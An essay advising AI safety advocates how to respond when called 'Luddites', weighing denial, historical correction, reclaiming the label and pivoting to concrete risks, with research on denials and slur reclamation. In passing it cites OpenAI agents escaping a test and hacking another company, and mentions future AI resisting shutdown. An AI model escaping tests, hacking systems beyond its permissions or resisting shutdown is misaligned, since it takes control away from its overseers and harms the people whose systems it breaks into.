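AI safety advocates could safely ignore David Friedberg's remark about "a Luddite idea" on the *All-In* podcast. He was talking about jobs, which are not most advocates' main concern, and a public reply would have repeated the insult to people who had never heard the podcast.

Advocates who never discuss the word risk leaving Friedberg and Merchant to settle its meaning. NPR quoted Friedberg in a piece about the word, and the reply came from Brian Merchant, who said that a Luddite asks what a technology will do to society and whether making somebody rich is a good enough reason to use it. These are fair questions, but they have little to do with losing control of AI. A guest who is asked "Are you a Luddite?" on a live programme can't ignore the word anyway, because the host will wait for an answer.

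### Denying it

PauseAI's supporters rejected the label when Transformer described protest groups as "anti-AI". One wrote that PauseAI was "anti-AGI", meaning opposed to machines of general human-level ability, and that this was "COMPLETELY different". Another quoted the group's FAQ, where it describes most of its people as techno-optimists and many as "gadget lovers" who have worked on AI. PauseAI also says there that it does not want to ban all AI, only the development of the largest general-purpose systems.

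The objection worked with a receptive newsletter, but supporters had to repeat it. A reader pointed out under a later Transformer article that PauseAI rejects the phrase "anti-AI activist group".

Listing the technologies one likes can persuade people who sincerely think the advocate hates machines, but it doesn't answer a critic who knows otherwise. Robert Atkinson, whose think tank, ITIF, gave AI "alarmists" its Luddite Award, had already conceded that Elon Musk was no Luddite. His complaint, which ITIF quotes, was that "their tone scares people". Listing the cars and rockets Musk's companies had built would not have addressed that complaint.

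A denial may also plant the idea it denies. In *There was not, they did not*, Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017) played 292 people, mostly first-year psychology students, a description of a house that listed six objects as present and six as absent. A memory test covered these twelve objects and six the recording had not mentioned. People who took the test straight away wrongly remembered the denied objects about as often as the unmentioned ones. The 81 people in the analysis who took it a week later wrongly remembered an average of 3.01 of the six denied objects, but only 1.84 of the unmentioned ones. They correctly remembered only 3.58 of the six present objects, so they had largely forgotten which objects the recording had described as present and which as absent.

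Maciuszek and Polczyk acknowledge that merely mentioning an object might have the same effect as denying it. If so, a host who says "Luddite" has already caused most of the harm, and a short denial adds little to it. The risk is greater for an advocate who raises the word unprompted, for example in a leaflet headed "We are not Luddites".

Saying "I've written software for twenty years" may work better than saying "I'm not a Luddite", because denying a label can bring it to mind. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, showed 51 students descriptions such as "Tom is not a tidy person" and timed how quickly they judged whether a second sentence fitted him. People handled a denial well if they had a ready idea of its opposite, as "not guilty" means "innocent". Without one, the denial made them think of the trait it denied. Hearing that John is "not romantic",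 for instance, can make people think of flowers and love letters. English has no everyday opposite of "Luddite", so an advocate who denies being one may well leave listeners picturing someone smashing machines.

Even a denial backed by facts may not fully undo the harm of a false accusation. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 437 and 517 Americans, in which mock social media posts accused fictional politicians of misconduct and then refuted the accusation. Participants still rated these politicians lower than ones who had not been accused. The difference was a Cohen's d of 0.56 and 0.50 immediately, and 0.27 in both experiments about half an hour later. It was still 0.27 after two days in the second experiment.

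These results do not show that the politicians should have kept quiet, because they were compared with people who had never been accused. The results also apply poorly to "Luddite", which is closer to a charge of foolishness than of misconduct and leaves much less to refute. An advocate who denies being a Luddite should do so briefly and then say something more memorable than the denial.

### Correcting the history

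Merchant used this answer on NPR, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, opens an essay with it. It works best in a lecture or a long podcast, where there is time to explain what the Luddites wanted. Many listeners will be surprised, and some will wonder what else they have misunderstood about people who object to a technology.

However, the accurate history isn't entirely flattering. A well-read opponent can answer that Luddites murdered a mill owner and tried to keep women off the knitting frames. Goedecke (2026), in *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*, accuses them of "a kind of proto-fascism", by which he means they idealised a mythical past and blamed immigrants and women for taking their jobs. This goes too far, because the apprenticeship rules the knitters wanted to enforce were real laws. But having to explain all this would distract an advocate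 from discussing AI.

The Luddites' violence is a bigger problem. After the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, PauseAI would gain very little from a televised discussion of when it is acceptable to smash other people's machines. Even if an advocate wins the argument about the 1810s, they have shown only that some textile workers were right about their wages.

### Accepting the name

Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) goes beyond correcting the history and asks readers to adopt the name. It describes a modern Luddite as someone who refuses to let companies, alone or with the government, decide how society will use a technology. Google and Microsoft donate to Brookings, so the name has become respectable even at an institution that technology companies help fund.

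This is a strong answer for people whose main concern is power in the workplace. The essay argues for rules on how employers may monitor staff and on where AI may replace human decision-makers. It calls safety protocols for AI developers necessary, but says they don't address the central question of who holds power. An advocate who fears human extinction would therefore be adopting the name of a different campaign. The students in the new campus Luddite clubs that NPR describes have even less in common with that advocate, since they are mostly giving up smartphones and worrying about social media.

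Psychologists have studied people who adopt an insult as a label for themselves, mostly with slurs for ethnic or sexual minorities. *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (Galinsky et al., 2013) reports ten experiments. People were more willing to use a slur for themselves when they thought their group had power. Those who used it felt more powerful, observers saw them and their group as more powerful, and the word came to seem less negative. None of this happened with neutral words such as "woman".

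Some of these experiments were small, with about 74 participants each on average and effect sizes between 0.52 and 0.65. Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues repeated part of the work in *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets* (2024). They asked gay men to remember an occasion when they had used a homophobic word for themselves, or when another gay man or a heterosexual man had used it for them. In one study, 158 men each recalled one of these occasions, and in a second study, 99 men each recalled all three. The men rated how negative the word felt and how powerful they felt, from 1 to 7.

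| Who used the word | Negativity (158 men) | Power (158 men) | Negativity (99 men) | Power (99 men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 4.33 | 5.19 | 3.58 | 5.55 |
| Another gay man | 3.93 | 4.24 | 4.04 | 4.25 |
| A heterosexual man | 6.25 | 2.92 | 6.30 | 2.46 |

The differences are large, but the men were remembering very different situations. In the study of 158 men, 85% of the memories involving a heterosexual man described an insult or an attack, compared with 11% of the memories in which the man used the word himself. A joke among friends feels better than abuse in the street. So the results don't show that adopting a word makes it hurt less when an enemy uses it, or what bystanders think.

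Advocates mostly need to know how bystanders will react to their answer. Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026) describes seven studies by Gloria Cheng, Jennifer Whitson and Cynthia Wang that compared claiming a slur ("I am X") with rejecting it ("I am not X"). In one, participants read a social media post in which a Latino man did one or the other. In another, participants chatted online with a woman whose blog title either claimed or rejected a slur, and they were significantly less likely to want her to lead a joint task if it claimed the slur. When people claimed the slur, observers found the word less offensive but the person less likable and less worthy of a job or promotion. The backlash came mainly from people who most strongly believed that existing social hierarchies are fair.

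Kellogg Insight gives no effect sizes, so the personal drawback could be small. The gain in power is also uncertain. In *The use and perception of reclaimed group labels*, the choice of label did not affect how powerful lesbian women seemed, and gay men who used a derogatory label seemed to have less agency.

Unlike all these words, "Luddite" names an opinion, which people can give up. Advocates may still be able to reclaim it, as Trump's supporters did with "deplorables", an example Popa-Wyatt gives in *Reclamation*. But Popa-Wyatt also reports that reclaiming a word has not brought the benefits where people think the contempt is deserved, or where the group seems to have too little power. An accelerationist who believes the Luddites stood in the way of two centuries of prosperity will think the contempt is deserved.

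Reclaiming a word also takes a group of people who want it. Activists publicly adopted "queer" together in the late 1980s and 1990s, after gay people had already won some acceptance. PauseAI's self-described techno-optimists are unlikely to do the same with "Luddite". An AI researcher who accepts the name may also give people the impression that they are bad with computers.

### Going straight to the risk and the rule

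An advocate can say what might go wrong and what the law should require, rather than discussing the word "Luddite". Aircraft and medicines are useful comparisons because most people fly and take pills, and few of them think that aviation safety regulators oppose flying.

Research on corrections gives this answer some support. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) told people about a politician's sudden resignation and hinted at a link to a scandal. Giving them another explanation for the resignation repaired the politician's reputation better than a denial did, even a denial backed by good evidence. "Luddite" is also an explanation for why someone wants to restrict AI. An advocate can replace it with a better one, such as concern about incidents like the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face.

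The psychologist Ruth Mayo has given similar advice, according to Nyhan (2008). She suggested that someone correcting the myth that Saddam Hussein was behind the September 11 attacks should name who was responsible without mentioning Hussein. She admitted that this isn't always possible, and that a denial or silence is sometimes the only real option.

PauseAI mixed the two approaches in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. It wrote, "We are not so-called doomers", and then said it believed a pause was entirely achievable. The second statement would have been stronger alone, because a reader can see that people who expect to succeed are not in despair.

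This answer can sound evasive, particularly if the interviewer asks twice. The comparisons also have weak points that a good reporter will find. Engineers can test an aircraft's wing by bending it until it breaks, but there is no agreed test for whether a very capable AI model will stay under control. Drug trials take years, and some patients die waiting. Brookings compares AI rules with zoning and environmental review, a poor choice for an audience of builders, many of whom blame those procedures for delaying homes and power lines.

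### Which allies does each answer attract?

Accepting the name may please actors, nurses and other workers who fear that employers will use AI against them. It may also appeal to people fighting a data centre, although someone worried about an electricity bill may not want to be called a Luddite. Engineers and legislators who like the technology industry are the most likely to be put off. If the findings about slurs also apply to the word "Luddite", legislators who think the industry has earned its influence would react worst.

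Denying the label could offend allies. "We love technology, unlike the Luddites" reassures an engineer but insults a union member who admires the Luddites. PauseAI and SAG-AFTRA have signed the same declaration on AI, and a careless sentence like this could damage that alliance. An advocate can avoid the problem by describing the technology they build or use, without comparing themselves to anyone.

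Software engineers have a particular difficulty with the name "Luddite". Goedecke, himself one, argues that his colleagues resemble the mechanics who built the power looms, not the weavers who lost their work. Software has always done jobs that people would otherwise be paid to do, and he lists travel agencies, typing pools and video rental stores among the things it displaced. He calls it "undignified" to object only when automation threatens programmers.

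He adds that the same thing happened to the mechanics. By the early 1850s, better tools let employers replace them with cheaper, less skilled workers. Their protest lasted four months before the money ran out. *The Times* dismissed it as "merely the cry of the handloom weavers".

Goedecke's argument about hypocrisy is good, but a hypocrite's complaint can still be correct. He also narrowed the argument after readers objected. He agreed that some software does work no human could do, excused engineers who have not profited from automation, and said that people can oppose AI for reasons unrelated to automation. A programmer who fears losing control of AI has one of those reasons. For that programmer, "I help to build these systems, and they worry me" is a much better answer than "I'm a Luddite", because Goedecke's argument doesn't apply to it.

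Party politics also complicates the choice. One reader of Transformer warned that tying AI safety to a list of left-wing causes would make it useless with a right-wing administration. The reader argued that both mass unemployment and extinction can alarm the populist right if campaigners use its language. This is one reader's opinion, but many Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were worried about AI's pace. Merchant's version of Luddism, which is hostile to big technology companies, might appeal to some of them, but others will see "Luddite" as a left-wing word.

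Nobody has measured any of these reactions. Advocates can't give each audience a completely different answer, because anyone can compare the clips. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from a supporter of AI, says its writer respects people who sincerely fear extinction but is troubled by organisations that survey the public for whatever message turns people against AI. An advocate who claimed to be a proud Luddite to one audience and a gadget lover to another would confirm that concern.

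### Three replies

Suppose the advocate is a software engineer who wants companies to test their most powerful AI models before release. Someone has just called this person a Luddite.

To a television host:

> "Before passengers board a new kind of airliner, its maker has to show a regulator that it's safe. I want the same for the most powerful AI models. This year OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company."

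The advocate has no time to explain who the Luddites of the 1810s were, and most viewers don't care whether the label is accurate. The reply gives them a familiar comparison, a rule and a real event. If the host repeats the question, the advocate should say "No" and go back to the tests, because dodging the question twice would look worse than denying the label.

To a sceptical technology reporter:

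> "I've written software for fifteen years and I use AI most days. The law I support covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train. I can send you the text and the best criticism of it I've read."

An advocate can deny being a Luddite without using the word, by describing their own work in technology and then what the bill they support would do. A technology reporter can check both, and will probably be more interested in the bill's exact scope than in a comparison with airliners. Offering a critic's argument shows that the advocate has considered it. The description of their work has to be true, so a philosopher who has never written a program should start with the bill.

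To a trade-union audience:

> "The Luddites were skilled workers who wanted a say in how their employers used machines, and I agree with them on that. You should have a say in how your employer uses AI. My biggest fear is that companies will build systems nobody can control, so I want them to test first."

Union members have a practical interest in the history, so it is worth a sentence here. The words "on that" limit the agreement, so the advocate isn't endorsing frame-breaking or the exclusion of women. In the last sentence, the advocate admits to having come mainly about something else. Leaving that out might win more applause, but union members would have reason to feel used when they found out later. Someone may also ask whose jobs the advocate's own software replaced, and it would be wise to have an honest answer ready.

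A programme could air all three replies in a row without any of them contradicting another. That is partly why the version for the reporter leaves out "I'm not a Luddite".

### When the advocate does want to stop a technology

A list of favourite gadgets is a poor answer from someone who wants to halt the most advanced AI. The honest reply begins with "yes":

> "Yes, I want to stop this one until someone can show how to keep it under control. That would delay some good things, perhaps including new medicines. I think the danger is serious enough to justify the delay."

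An advocate who wants a pause should be ready to explain what would end it, because a pause with no possible end is a ban. If they want a permanent ban, they should say so and leave out the word "until".

PauseAI distinguishes the largest systems from all other AI, which matters to anyone who fears losing a translation app. But *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that the claim to support all technology except AI will become less believable over time. If AI can replace human labour, simple economic models predict that growth will speed up about tenfold or more, and AI will drive nearly all of it. Stopping AI would then be much like stopping technology altogether. The essay compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880.

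The argument is right that the exception may not stay small, and advocates should stop describing it as if it meant giving up almost nothing. The comparison with electricity is less convincing. Electricity killed people by shock and fire, but a power station could not copy itself or resist being switched off. An AI that could do nearly all human work would be much harder to control than today's models if it turned against its makers. The forecast of such an AI therefore implies a greater danger as well as a greater loss from pausing.
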